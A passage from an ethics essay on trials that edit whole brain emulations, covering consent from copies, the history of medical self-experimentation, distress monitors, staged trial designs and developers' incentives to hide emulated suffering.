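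The laboratory could also easily manipulate the average by changing the number of controls. If it used a single control for all 13 variants, 11 of 14 copies would come to harm, or 79%. If it started a hundred controls for each variant, the figure would fall below 1%, though the same 11 variants would be harmed. A copy should therefore base its decision on the risk to the edited branch, and the staff should quote only that figure.

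Before the branching, it is unclear whether the person has anything to be uncertain about, since one branch will certainly be edited and the other will certainly be the control. The staff could create real uncertainty by waking both branches in identical rooms without telling either which it is. Each could then promise to accept the edit if it turns out to be the one chosen. This promise gives the edited branch some protection, because whoever makes it may have to keep it. An original who expects to die in the scan, and thinks the copy will be someone else, takes no such risk. Her promise is more like a mother's promise that her grown-up son will join the army. A branch that already knew it was the control would have no better standing to volunteer its twin.

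Many people think that someone who agrees to draw lots for a dangerous job and loses ought to do it. The branch chosen for editing might have a similar duty to keep its promise. But research ethics does not enforce such duties. A patient in a randomised trial agrees to accept whichever treatment chance assigns, and may still leave after learning which one it is. The branch's promise is evidence that it thought the arrangement fair, but it does not give researchers permission to edit the branch after it refuses.

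The control must also consent, because it would live under the laboratory's management, repeat the memory tests and perhaps watch its twin deteriorate. The Patheos blogger also asks what should happen when the trial ends. Both branches might want to carry on, or the control might want to merge with an improved twin, and she is unsure whether merging would differ from death. Nobody knows how to merge two emulations, so a volunteer should assume that agreeing to branch means creating a second person permanently.

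### Pressure on a copy that needs the laboratory

A copy cannot refuse freely if its existence depends on the goodwill of the people asking for its consent. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which one party is vulnerable to another when it needs something to flourish that it can get only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. A copy is vulnerable to the laboratory in this sense because the laboratory supplies the computing that keeps it running.

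Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so each part of the definition suggests a way to reduce it. The copy would be less vulnerable if other organisations could run it, or if the laboratory had less discretion over its upkeep. He also argues that creating such a dependent being may be permissible if the people in control can be relied on to treat it justly, but would be wrong in a world of sadists. Real laboratories fall between these two cases, so the rules that constrain them matter more than their intentions.

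Even kind staff would put pressure on the copy to consent. At the estimated 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour, a copy that took a week to think would cost between 3.4 and 13.4 million dollars, and it would know this. A laboratory that had to keep a copy running for years after it refused would badly want it to consent. An independent trustee could hold the money for the copy's upkeep before the staff start it, on terms that don't depend on its answer. The copy should also have an adviser whom the laboratory does not employ, and be able to talk to its family.

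If a copy refuses, the staff could start a new copy from the saved state, which has never heard the question, and ask again. This is another form of pressure that no living volunteer faces. Suppose each new copy has a 10% chance of agreeing, because of small differences in its mood or in how the staff phrase the question. The chance that at least one of 20 copies agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That agreement would look voluntary to anyone who saw only the last conversation. A refusal should therefore count for every copy from the same saved state, and reviewers need a record of every copy the laboratory starts.

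### Edits that nobody has designed yet

The laboratory might want the original to agree in advance to any edits its researchers later think of. Medical biobanks, which store blood and tissue, often ask donors for such broad consent. This is reasonable for biobanks because a blood sample cannot suffer and the main risk is to the donor's privacy. The original could similarly agree to the storage of her scan and to future tests on isolated circuits. She should know that she may not be able to change her mind. Feygin and colleagues point out that volunteers for the Human Genome Project could not remove their DNA sequences from a public database.

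Broad consent cannot cover edits to an awake copy, because the risk depends on the particular edit. A person who was told before the scan about slowing the breakdown of dopamine would not know the dangers of an edit invented ten years later. Saved states make this worse because they do not age. A copy started after ten years would remember signing the form as if it were yesterday, and would not know what the laboratory had since learned or which of its friends had died. The staff would have to bring it up to date before asking for its consent.

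An agreement also has to specify how many copies it covers. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put a mind to work without its informed consent if it can give it, but that consent is not always enough. They worry that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass. A volunteer who would accept one risky trial has not agreed to a thousand, and without a limit, each further copy is protected only by the temperament it shares with her, which may make it too willing to agree.

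### Who should be scanned first

Feygin and colleagues would accept only volunteers between 21 and 65 as candidates for the first upload. The upper limit is the age at which American airline pilots must retire. After an application and long personality tests, the remaining candidates would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that anyone with doubts could leave before the scan. This plan is modeled on NASA's early astronaut training, which began with a year of instruction and about 570 hours of classes. Feygin and colleagues would also exclude the research staff and their relatives, who might feel obliged to volunteer.

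These are sensible precautions, but some of the other criteria serve a different purpose. Feygin and colleagues expect the first emulation to become superintelligent, so they want somebody compassionate, rather passive and averse to conflict. Such a person would be a very poor choice for a trial of edits, because she would find it hard to refuse the laboratory, and so would every copy of her. A better candidate would be someone with a record of saying no to people she depended on, such as an employee who had refused an improper order.

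They would also prefer experienced AI researchers, ideally a whole team of AI safety researchers. These researchers would understand the work, but someone who believes it might prevent a catastrophe could feel as much pressure to take part as a staff member would.

The volunteer's health matters as well, because the scan would destroy the brain. Sandberg compares the procedure to an assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A healthy forty-year-old would be giving up decades of life, while someone with a fatal illness would lose much less. But dying volunteers may see the scan as their only hope of survival and agree to any conditions attached to it. The laboratory could reduce this pressure by offering the scan even to volunteers who would not consider edits. An upper age limit of 65 would exclude most people who are dying, and testing memory and judgment directly would be a fairer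 way to exclude people whose minds have begun to fail.

The volunteer's relatives have an interest too, since her memories contain their secrets. Feygin and colleagues suggest extending informed consent to them. Giving every relative a veto would probably make recruitment impossible, but the laboratory could promise not to search the copy's memories for anything the trial does not need.

### A consent procedure for the memory trials

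The laboratory, which has one volunteer and 13 candidate edits left, could proceed as follows.

1. Recruiters from outside the laboratory find a volunteer and give her several months to reconsider. She agrees to the scan, to its storage for a fixed number of years and to the waking of one copy. She does not agree to any edits, and she can have the scan even if she says that she would refuse them all.
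2. A trustee receives enough money to run the copy for an agreed period that does not depend on its answers. A second organisation keeps the means to run it if the laboratory closes or mistreats it.
3. The staff choose the emulation's parameters, wake one copy at normal speed and tell it what it is. It has a month to settle, at a cost of 14 to 58 million dollars, and meets its independent adviser.
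4. The staff describe one edit, including the estimate that about 11 of the 13 would do damage, and give the copy a week to decide. They also explain that it could be unable to withdraw once the edit begins, and what they would do then.
5. If the copy agrees, the staff branch it and wake both branches without telling them which is which. After each branch has confirmed its agreement, the staff draw lots, tell both the result and ask the chosen branch once more. If either branch refuses at any stage, the trial of that edit ends, and both go on living in a simulated home.
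6. The staff start again from step 4 for each further edit, and they put the question to an unedited copy, because a variant's answer might be a product of its first edit.

A last-minute refusal would leave the trustee with two people to support instead of one, so the staff have good reason to explain the risks fully at step 4. With an 11 in 13 chance of damage, a sensible copy would refuse at that step, and the Nuremberg Code would probably forbid the trial even if the copy agreed. The laboratory would then have to go back to partial models and mice. If better screening reduced the risk to one in ten, the staff could ask again, but they should ask the copy that refused, not a new one that doesn't know the earlier figure.

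## Researchers who edit copies of themselves

A copy that knew its odds would probably refuse the memory edits, so the laboratory might look for someone eager to go first, and one of its own researchers might offer. Doctors and scientists have often tested ideas on their own bodies, and many people admire them for it because they chose the danger they faced. A researcher who edits a copy of herself may think she is doing the same thing, but if the edit goes wrong, the copy has to live with it.

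### Four self-experiments

In 1900 the American army doctor Walter Reed led a commission in Cuba to study how yellow fever spreads. According to MDDUS's *DIY research*, an article from a British medical defence organisation, the commission decided to experiment on its own members before looking for volunteers. While Reed was in Washington, mosquitoes that had fed on yellow fever patients fed on two junior doctors, James Carroll and Jesse Lazear. Both fell ill. Carroll recovered, but Lazear died at 34. In his published account, Reed blamed Lazear's infection on a chance bite in a hospital, so it is not certain that the infection was part of the experiment.

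In 1929 the German doctor Werner Forssmann threaded a urethral catheter from a vein in his arm into his heart and took an X-ray to prove it, as *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (2026) recounts. His adviser had forbidden the attempt. His employer dismissed him, took him back and dismissed him again, and he worked for a time as a lumberjack, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. In 1956 he shared a Nobel Prize with the two men who had brought the technique into patient care.

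The Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of *Helicobacter pylori* in 1984, after failing to infect piglets with it. He and the pathologist Robin Warren suspected that the bacterium caused stomach ulcers. Marshall developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer, so his experiment supported only part of their theory, that the bacterium could make a healthy stomach sick. He treated the gastritis with antibiotics. He and Warren shared the 2005 Nobel Prize. *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) cites an estimate that their work has saved millions of lives.

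In 2020, the Croatian virologist Beata Halassy treated her own breast cancer, which had come back for the second time. She injected the tumour seven times with a measles vaccine virus and then three times with a virus that normally infects animals, both of which she had grown in her laboratory. Her oncologists monitored her and were ready to step in with conventional treatment. She co-authored the case report, *An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer* (Forčić, Mršić and colleagues, 2024). The tumour measured 2.47 cubic centimetres on scans before treatment and 0.91 when surgeons removed it two months later, by which time it no longer invaded the skin or the chest muscle.

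Halassy had no recurrence in the next 45 months, whereas the cancer had previously returned after 22 and 21 months. The viruses may be only part of the reason, because surgeons had removed the tumour and Halassy then took trastuzumab, a standard drug for one type of breast cancer, for a year. The case is fairly good evidence that the injections made surgery easier, but weak evidence that they prevented a relapse.

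### How many self-experimenters have died

The physician Allen Weisse counted 465 documented self-experiments in the two centuries after 1800. According to Pugh and colleagues, eight of the experimenters died as a direct result, a rate of about 1.7%. Others survived with lasting injuries.

The true rate is uncertain, because experiments that taught nothing were less likely to be recorded, whether or not they hurt anyone. Weisse's starting date also leaves out early chemists who tasted their own products. One of them, Carl Wilhelm Scheele, died at 44 of suspected heavy metal poisoning, according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters Step Up for Science*. Even so, a researcher who tried one of the 13 memory edits would face about an 85% chance of damage to her mind, and few of Weisse's experimenters are likely to have expected a risk that high.

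### The Nuremberg exception

The Nuremberg Code bans deadly or disabling experiments, except "perhaps" those in which "the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". This exception could mean that a researcher may risk her own life, or that she may risk other people's lives as long as she is also a subject.

The drafting history supports the more dangerous reading. In *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, Annas (2010) explains that the prosecutors expected the Nazi doctors to point out that the American government had also knowingly risked subjects' lives, above all in Reed's yellow fever experiments. The two doctors who advised the prosecution therefore drafted an exception to cover those experiments. Leo Alexander's version mentioned Reed by name, although Reed was never a subject. Andrew Ivy's version described experimenters who served as subjects "along with non-scientific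 personnel".

Annas, a professor of health law, thinks the judges should have left the exception out. He argues that if an experiment will probably kill volunteers, the researcher's willingness to die with them does nothing to justify it. Pugh and colleagues accept that the exception seems to free self-experimenters from the usual limits on risk, but they follow Annas in explaining it by history rather than ethics. They think a self-experimenter who wants to publish should have to show that the risk was reasonable.

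The legend of the yellow fever doctors also helped to shield medical researchers from regulation, as Dhai describes in *The research ethics evolution*. When Reed died a few years later because of a colleague's mistake, people wrongly believed that he too had died from volunteering, which added to the idea that researchers were exceptionally moral.

The French immunologist Daniel Zagury acted on a similar idea in the 1980s. According to the Daily Herald, he thought he could not give his experimental AIDS vaccine to anyone else before trying it himself. Soon after injecting himself, he gave it to a small group of children in Zaire. Three adults who later received the product died. Investigators eventually dropped their case against him, but the American National Institutes of Health restricted its collaborations with him. Injecting himself showed that he was sincere but gave him very little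 evidence about whether the vaccine was safe for the children.

### What ethics committees do now

Committees treat self-experiments inconsistently. Some told Weisse that they might refuse to approve any self-experiment, while others, like the one in Halassy's case, consider the practice outside their remit. Pugh and colleagues think both responses are mistaken. In their view, performing a self-experiment privately is the experimenter's own business if it endangers nobody else, uses no institutional resources and involves no assistants. Publishing it can affect other people, some of whom may imitate it, so research standards then apply.

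Annas, by contrast, wants a committee to review any study in which several investigators are subjects, even a harmless one such as a Danish test of whether the body absorbs alcohol through the feet. He considers an experiment on oneself alone to be self-indulgence rather than research. That description fits one of his examples, a doctor who compared two bicycles on his way to work, but not Marshall, who was testing a theory about human stomachs in general.

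Some self-experimenters have defended going without review. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* (2014) reports an experiment done without committee approval, in which the only subject was the paper's author. The paper argues that no institution was involved, so nobody could have coerced the subject, that a psychiatrist had found the subject competent, and that the Declaration of Helsinki does not mention self-experiments. The blogger cbuck, who writes about drinking "vaccine beer" and testing his own blood, goes further, saying that committees should have no say in what he does with his own body.

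Neither defence would help an emulated researcher much. She would probably run on somebody else's computers, and staff would have to apply the edit and watch over her afterwards, so her experiment could hardly be private in Pugh and colleagues' sense.

### The case for and against going first

People who defend self-experiments usually begin by arguing that the experimenter is well informed. Pugh and colleagues note that nobody has to disclose anything to a self-experimenter, so she only needs to understand the risk. Marshall understood his bacterium better than the doctors who doubted him. But experts also make mistakes about their own cases. Halassy expected her tumour to be of a type for which existing drugs work poorly, and she started the injections as soon as the baseline tests were done. The biopsy later showed that the cancer had changed into the type that trastuzumab treats. The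 designer of a memory edit would be in a worse position, since she would be running the trial to learn effects that nobody could predict.

A researcher cannot exploit herself as she could exploit a volunteer, so the usual fear of a powerful party using a weaker one disappears. Going first also reassures other people. According to the blogger o957's reading notes, *Self-Experimentation And Its Role In Medical Research* (2025), Weisse quotes the American virologist Tom Rivers as saying that if someone offered him an untried vaccine without having taken it, he would tell that person to go to hell. A developer who knows she must take the first dose also has a strong reason to check it carefully beforehand.

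A researcher who tests her own idea on herself may see what she hopes to see. The results supported the experimenter's hypothesis in 89% of Weisse's cases, according to Discover's *These five doctors experimented on themselves and made big breakthroughs*. Only half of the randomised trials in the review by Ineichen and colleagues were positive. The comparison is loose, because self-experiments often tested whether something was possible or harmful rather than whether it cured a disease, and failures were less likely to be recorded. But the gap is large enough to give some reason to suspect bias. Pugh and colleagues also point out that results from one person are hard to generalise.

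That last weakness would matter less if the laboratory wanted to enhance the researcher's own emulation and then run many copies of it, because she would be the right subject. Her results would still provide little evidence about the effects of editing anyone else.

Junior staff may not be free to refuse. Carroll and Lazear took the bites while Reed, their chief, was away. The same worry led Feygin and colleagues to exclude research staff from the first scan, a policy modeled on a Human Genome Project rule about DNA donors. They add that a team could not stay objective while emulating a friend or colleague. Their reasons apply more strongly to a junior researcher who is already an emulation and depends on the laboratory for her computing. Only someone with the authority to cancel the trial should therefore be allowed to go first, which in Cuba would have meant Reed.

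### Editing oneself and carrying on as the variant

The history of self-experimentation best supports a researcher who has the staff edit her while she runs and who starts no other copy. She would have to be an emulation already, since the scan would kill a living person. Like Forssmann, she makes the decision and lives with the result. A large edit might leave somebody who barely counts as the same person, but patients accept a similar possibility when they agree to brain surgery. A saved state from before the edit could help the staff repair her. If they started it as a second copy, though, she would no longer be the only one affected, and she might take the risk more lightly if she expected them to do this.

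Self-editing also limits how many minds can be damaged. Suppose the researcher tries the 13 edits on herself in random order and has each harmless one removed before the next. About 11 of them do damage, and the first damaging one would presumably end the series, so at most one mind would be damaged. But the first edit would have only a 2 in 13 chance of being safe, so she would most likely find nothing useful. Editing 13 copies would find both safe edits but damage 11 minds. Self-editing would therefore be easier to defend, but a slow way to find enhancements.

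A researcher who edits herself without making a copy would have no unedited twin for comparison. She could partly make up for this if the staff can switch the edit on and off, as with a change to the rate at which dopamine breaks down. For each of six pairs of weeks, a program could choose at random which week to switch it on, without telling her or the person scoring the tests. If the edit did nothing, she would have a 1/2⁶, or about 1.6%, chance of scoring better in the edited week all six times. This design would reduce the bias common in self-experiments, although she might guess which week was which, and she would retain anything she learned with the edit on after it was switched off.

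### Editing a copy while the researcher carries on

A researcher who edits a copy of herself and goes on with her own life has little of what people admire in self-experimenters. The copy inherits her understanding of the edit, but she can exploit the copy because it depends on her and she controls its surroundings. She also does not share its risk. Reed was likewise safe while other people fell ill, whereas Zagury at least injected himself before he turned to anyone else.

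She might reply that the copy is herself, so the harm falls on her, and on some theories of identity she would be right. Even then, the person deciding whether to try the next edit would never feel the damage from the last one. Lazear, who died, and Marshall, who developed gastritis, each had only one body to harm. A researcher who felt nothing might think of herself as brave while she worked through all 13 edits and damaged 11 copies.

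Weisse notes that people expected vaccine developers to inoculate their families and close colleagues as well as themselves. A researcher's copy is more like one of those relatives than like the developer. Hardly anyone would now accept a scientist's confidence in a vaccine as a reason to test it on her sister. A copy needs the same protection, including being asked for its own consent.

### Drawing lots after copying

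The researcher could instead use the blind draw from the branching trial, in which both branches agree to the edit before learning which of them will receive it. Neither branch then volunteers the other for a risk it does not share. The yellow fever experiment would have been fairer to its junior doctors if every member of the commission, including Reed, had drawn lots to decide who would be bitten by the mosquitoes. The draw also leaves an unedited branch as a control, which a researcher who edits only herself lacks.

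The two branches share the risk only until the draw. After that, the edited branch bears any damage, while the other has the results and any prize they bring. Forssmann took the risk and received the prize, but here the edited branch may get nothing. If the unedited branch then directed the trial, it would be in the same position as a researcher who edits a copy. Somebody else should run the trial, and both branches should agree before the draw that the edited one has an equal claim to the credit, the money and the computing.

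Adding more control branches would also weaken the deterrent, because it lowers each branch's risk of being edited without making the edit safer. The draw resembles a self-experiment only when there are two branches, or when each branch would agree to the edit even if it knew it would be chosen.

Editing oneself with no other branch therefore keeps the moral force of the precedent, though the evidence is as weak as self-experiments have always produced. The draw keeps some of that force, and editing a copy while carrying on keeps almost none. But even the version closest to Forssmann's would fail the test of reasonable risk that Pugh and colleagues apply. They ask how large the known risk is, whether anyone could reduce it, whether more research could be done first without the subject losing her chance to benefit, and whether the benefits are worth the risk. Halassy had a growing cancer and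 could not wait for years of trials. A healthy researcher who wants a better memory loses little by waiting until better screening has removed most of the damaging edits.

Someone who wants the edit for her own sake might have a stronger case than the scientist who designed it. The Patheos blogger would offer a change in moral instincts to people who are painfully aware that theirs are poor and want to improve. Such a volunteer would be closer to Halassy than to Marshall, because she would be trying to fix her own problem. She would also have a reason to accept a higher risk than a healthy researcher should, though not an 85% risk.

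## Limiting the suffering of failed variants

Someone who agrees to an edit still has to live with the result, and in the worked examples most edits do harm. Even with valid consent, a laboratory therefore needs ways to notice a variant's distress and end that distress quickly. According to *Can software suffer?*, Sandberg's 2014 paper called on modellers to "safeguard against software suffering". The obvious safeguards are close monitoring, short runs and virtual painkillers, but each fails in some cases.

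### What could go wrong for the variant

Pain does not require an injury. After a stroke in the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals, some people feel constant burning pain in a healthy limb. An edit that disrupted a variant's thalamus could cause the same kind of pain, and the staff would find nothing wrong with its simulated body. Panic could also arise without an outside cause. The brain produces a feeling of suffocation when it detects too much carbon dioxide in the blood, so a variant made oversensitive to carbon dioxide might feel suffocated while breathing normally.

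Memory edits seem more likely to cause confusion or something like psychosis. A variant that holds items in memory for too long might be unable to clear a sentence or an image from its mind. Drugs that raise dopamine levels, such as amphetamine, can cause paranoia and hallucinations in healthy people. Psychosis seems to involve dopamine mainly outside the prefrontal cortex, but this region influences the cells that release dopamine, so slowing dopamine breakdown there could have effects elsewhere.

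Bradley and Saad expect their fictional emulation Emma to suffer from painful memories, desperation and the strain of being mentally impaired. A failed variant could suffer in the same ways. It would remember the volunteer's family, and if the edit had slowed its thinking, it might understand what it had lost. An incoherent variant might still have feelings. Bradley and Saad think Emma plausibly has emotions even when her stream of consciousness is too disjointed for useful work.

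Some variants would be unable to report their distress. An edit could damage speech, or the ability to start any action, including complaining. Even a variant that can talk might not find the words to describe what it feels. Drugs that block dopamine sometimes cause akathisia, a restlessness so unpleasant that it has driven patients to attempt suicide. Doctors have mistaken it for a symptom of the original illness and raised the dose.

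### Why unusual states are hard to read

If a variant cannot report distress, the staff would have to look for it in the activity of its neurons. Before the scan, they could learn what to look for by recording the volunteer's brain while she rated mild pain or stress. But an edit may change how brain activity relates to feelings.

A distress monitor for emulations could depend on a sign that usually accompanies distress, and an edit might remove that sign while the distress remained. Anaesthetists have had a similar problem. Many of them use a device that converts brain waves into a number from 0 to 100, and aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. When researchers gave awake volunteers a muscle relaxant without any anaesthetic, the number fell below 60 in some of them, although they were fully conscious. The device had partly been measuring muscle activity, which normally falls when people lose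 consciousness.

Bradley and Saad argue that Emma would spend much of her training in states far outside the normal human range, which neuroscience might be unable to interpret. They also think she might suffer "alien harms", which humans cannot imagine, just as they cannot imagine a bat's sensory experiences. Sandberg told Ars Technica that software might experience "something even worse than suffering". A monitor trained on human distress would have no examples of such states.

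These worries apply less to a single edit on a faithful emulation, because its brain starts within the human range. The staff could apply the edit gradually and ask the variant how it felt at each step, while its answers were still fairly trustworthy. In the simple model of a memory circuit, activity fades over 0.1/(1 − *w*) seconds, where *w* is the feedback strength. Raising *w* from 0.90 in steps of 0.02 gives fading times of 1, 1.25, 1.7, 2.5 and 5 seconds, and at the next step the activity never fades. Staff who saw the time double in one step would have a reason to stop before the variant had anything like a seizure. Editing gradually would not warn them of harms that appear suddenly or weeks later.

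### Monitors and rules for stopping

A good monitor would combine the variant's neural activity, its behaviour, the state of its simulated body and its answers to questions at fixed intervals. When these measures passed a limit, a program would pause the variant, and it would experience nothing until somebody restarted it. Whether the staff may leave it paused or delete it is a separate question. The pause has to be automatic because a fast variant could suffer for many subjective hours before a technician responded. First runs should also be at normal speed or slower.

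The limit at which a monitor pauses a copy is difficult to set. For example, a hypothetical monitor might catch 90% of distressed copies and give one false alarm for every ten days a healthy copy lives. A trial lasting 1,800 subjective days would have up to 180 needless pauses. Staff who kept finding nothing wrong might raise the limit or restart copies without checking them, much as hospital staff respond less to alarms that are usually false. The 10% of distressed copies the monitor missed would probably be those whose distress least resembled a human's. Without another safeguard, they would suffer until the run ended.

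Pausing a distressed variant also prevents the staff from learning whether the distress would have passed. Many people with a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve, cannot understand speech through it at first and need months of practice. A memory edit might similarly be bewildering on the first day and welcome a month later. But the laboratory could learn this only by letting some variants remain distressed, so it should keep a variant running in distress only if the variant can still decide and asks to continue.

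Staff should write the stopping rules before the trial, because people who have spent years on an edit will be tempted to let a failing variant run another day. The rules should also require the laboratory to start one variant and wait to see how it reacts before starting another, even though it could easily start ten at once. In 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men at intervals of about ten minutes, and all six ended up in intensive care. The experts who reviewed the trial recommended leaving enough time to see how one subject reacts before treating the next.

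A laboratory testing an edit has to decide how many distressed variants should end the trial. Suppose that 5% of copies panic simply because they have woken up as software. If the laboratory abandons an edit as soon as one of its ten variants panics, it will wrongly abandon a harmless edit 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Waiting for a second case lowers that figure to about 9%, but a harmful edit will then hurt at least two variants instead of one. Unedited copies can help because they show how often copies panic without an edit.

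Written rules can cover only the harms that people foresaw. The laboratory could add a general rule to stop the experiment whenever nobody can interpret a variant's state. That would guard against unfamiliar harms, but it would also rule out some of the most successful edits, because a brain with a memory better than any human's might well produce patterns of activity that no human brain does.

### Running the trial in stages

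A staged trial reduces suffering by running copies with untested edits only briefly. Suppose the laboratory took its original list of 200 edits, before any tests on partial models or mice, and tested each edit on ten copies for 30 subjective days. The variants would live through 60,000 days in total, or about 164 years. The table shows an alternative that drops most edits after a day.

| Stage | Edits | Copies per edit | Days per copy | Total days |
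|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief check | 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| One week | 20 | 3 | 7 | 420 |
| Full trial | 4 | 10 | 30 | 1,200 |

The three stages add up to 1,820 days, or about five years, which is a saving of 97%. Two-thirds of those days go to edits that have already passed two checks. At the estimated 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour, computing would cost between 0.9 and 3.5 billion dollars instead of 29 to 115 billion, so the laboratory would have a financial reason to adopt the kinder design. (The figures leave out the unedited copies.)

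To see what the laboratory might lose, suppose that only 10 of the 200 edits are safe, the same 5% as in the mouse example. Of the other 190, 150 cause distress on the first day, 30 later in the first week and 10 after about two weeks. Assume for now that the monitor detects all distress as soon as it begins.

After the first day, 50 edits remain, including all 10 safe ones, but the next stage has room for only 20. One day's test scores would be little help in choosing them. If a useful edit adds 5 points to a memory score, and single copies' scores have a standard deviation of 10, a useless edit will outscore a useful one about 36% of the time. If the staff in effect choose at random, they can expect four safe edits among the 20. The week's run eliminates 12 harmful edits, and a random choice of four from the remaining eight would include about two safe ones, so the laboratory would lose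 eight of the original ten.

About 206 variants would suffer distress in the staged trial, compared with 1,900 if the laboratory started ten copies of every edit. But the staged trial loses so many good edits mainly because it limits the number of places at each stage, and those limits do little to protect variants. Suppose the staff instead started one copy of each edit, let it run for 30 days unless the monitor paused it, and started the other nine only if the first finished well. This trial would find all ten safe edits. It would take about 3,500 subjective days, nearly twice as many as the staged trial, but only 190 variants would suffer distress.

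That design depends heavily on the first copy. If a harmful edit caused distress in only a third of the copies, because of chance events during the run, a test on one copy would miss the harm two times out of three. A test on three copies would miss it about 30% of the time, and a test on ten about 2%. The staff could start a few more copies one at a time before starting the rest together.

None of these designs would catch harms that take longer than 30 days to appear. Some disorders develop slowly. If researchers give a rat a weak electrical stimulus to certain parts of its brain every day, it may show little reaction at first and have full seizures after a few weeks. If the ten late harms in the example took two months to appear, the laboratory would expect to finish the staged trial with four apparent successes, two of them harmful. The unstaged trial would do no better, since 10 of its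 20 apparent successes would be harmful.

The remedy is to extend the final stage to 90 days, which would bring the staged total to 4,220 days, still only 7% of the original 60,000. But the laboratory would then keep running 20 variants with harmful edits until their distress appeared, so it would need to watch them most closely in the last weeks, when staff might have begun to relax.

### Blocked pain and a humane environment

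A laboratory could try to prevent suffering instead of interrupting it. Sandberg's virtual painkillers would do nothing for fear and could hide some harms. Bradley and Saad add that disabling Emma's pain centre would probably harm her by impairing her ability to function. People born unable to feel pain, for example, often injure themselves badly without noticing. A simulated body need not suffer lasting injuries, but pain also helps people learn what to avoid, so a variant without it might do badly on tests of caution for that reason alone.

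A smaller change might do less damage. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, recognise pain but do not mind it. An editor might reproduce this condition so that a variant could still report pain. But some of these patients also fail to react to threats, and Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone could remove one psychological state and leave the rest of a mind intact. A better compromise would be to leave the pain system working and have the monitor switch on a painkiller when it pauses a copy. The copy would then resume without the pain, and the test would be valid up to the pause.

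A variant also needs decent living conditions. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg wants researchers to ensure a high quality of life for their virtual subjects. A human variant would need a convincing body, sleep, privacy and company. For company, it would have to run at normal speed, so that it could talk to friends and family, or have companions who ran as fast as it did. But good conditions can make a trial less informative, because an edit that leaves someone calm at home may leave her unable to cope with an argument or a bereavement. Bradley and Saad's fictional developer tests Emma by putting her through such experiences. A laboratory could begin with mild stress, such as a timed test, and tell the variant what was coming.

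According to Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks emulations in general will probably suffer little because people can easily control their virtual surroundings and even their brains. This is plausible for a settled society of emulations that uses well-tested adjustments. But researchers can't yet reliably control the brain of a trial variant, which receives an edit because nobody knows what the edit does. Oesterheld adds that people who suffer less probably care less about suffering, so emulations that rarely suffered might have less concern for others. A laboratory that wanted safer emulations would have to check whether blocking distress had made them callous.

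### Making up for suffering with pleasure

If some variants suffer despite these precautions, the laboratory might compensate them with pleasure. Bradley and Saad reject this kind of offsetting for Emma, partly because a good life for one version of her does not benefit the versions that suffered. They argue that a thief does not repair the wrong to the person he robbed by giving a stranger a generous gift.

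That argument is especially strong for a trial of edits, because the suffering and the benefits fall on different variants. Variants with safe edits might enjoy better memories for years, while those with harmful edits get only distress. Adding up pleasure and pain over the whole trial could make it look humane even if every failed variant had a wretched existence.

Bradley and Saad accept that pleasure might partly mitigate harm within one life. Schwitzgebel, whom they quote, allows that someone might be compensated afterwards with something she considers worth the injury, though she was still wronged. So the staff could remove the edit from a distressed variant and offer it a period of life that it would choose for itself. One good year for each of the 206 distressed variants in the staged trial would total about 75,000 days, 41 times as many as the trial itself. The computing would cost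 $36 billion at the lowest estimate. Few laboratories would pay that, which supports Bradley and Saad's doubt that developers would fund good lives for emulations.

Some variants could not enjoy compensation for their suffering. An edit that damaged the reward system might leave a variant unable to take pleasure in anything, and removing the edit might not reverse what its brain had learned in the meantime. The staff could stimulate its reward circuits directly, but it would be hard to tell whether this relieved its distress or only masked it.

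Bostrom and Shulman hold that people should try to avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if the mind would approve of having been created. On their view, a variant's later gratitude for a good year would not be enough to justify running it with an edit that would probably harm it. They also think there may be less excuse for harming digital minds than for similarly harming people or animals, because it may be easier to design digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering.

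### The incentive to hide suffering

Many of these safeguards rely on developers wanting to find distress. Bradley and Saad warn that Emma's developer has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, but not the suffering itself. Unlike a variant that suffers quietly, one that screams creates bad publicity, delays the trial and may attract regulators. The developer could avoid these problems by editing what the variant says or how its face moves, which might be easier than finding the cause of its distress.

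Bradley and Saad also describe how researchers can overlook suffering without hiding it. In 2024 a team used a supercomputer to simulate brain networks affected by Parkinson's disease, and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on people, had no limitations. There is little reason to think the simulation felt anything, but the remark is worrying as a general rule because researchers could apply it to more complete models.

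A laboratory can unintentionally select for edits that conceal distress. Suppose that 10 of the 190 harmful edits also stop a variant from showing distress. If the staff reject every edit whose variants look distressed, they will keep 20 that appear successful, half of which cause hidden suffering. If they then base new edits on those 20 and repeat the process, each round will favour edits that conceal distress better. Stricter monitoring based on the same signs would make this worse, because it would reject more of the edits that cause visible distress and none of those that conceal it.

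One defence is to keep some measures of distress out of the selection process. An outside team could record one that the editors never see, such as the level of a simulated stress hormone. If it rose in variants that had passed the ordinary monitor, the team would know that the laboratory was selecting for concealment. But once the staff started rejecting edits because of the hidden measure, it would become part of the selection too, and the team would need a new one.

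Bostrom and Shulman suggest that outsiders could use a digital mind to inspect private computers without leaking trade secrets. The inspector would have full access, report whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the visit. This would make it harder for a laboratory to run variants in secret or keep two sets of logs. But the inspector would have the same trouble as the monitors interpreting unfamiliar states. It would also forget each visit, so it could not learn from earlier cases unless someone kept a record of them.

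Penalties need careful design for the same reason. Bradley and Saad tentatively propose taxing AI systems based on how strongly a system shows signs of moral status and how badly its owner would be treating it if it had that status. A developer could lower its tax by treating its variants better, but also by editing out the signs. The tax would therefore have to be based on both the brain that the laboratory copied and the signs the variant shows, so that an emulation of a human being would still count as one after an edit had removed those signs.

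## Decision-making capacity and withdrawal during editing

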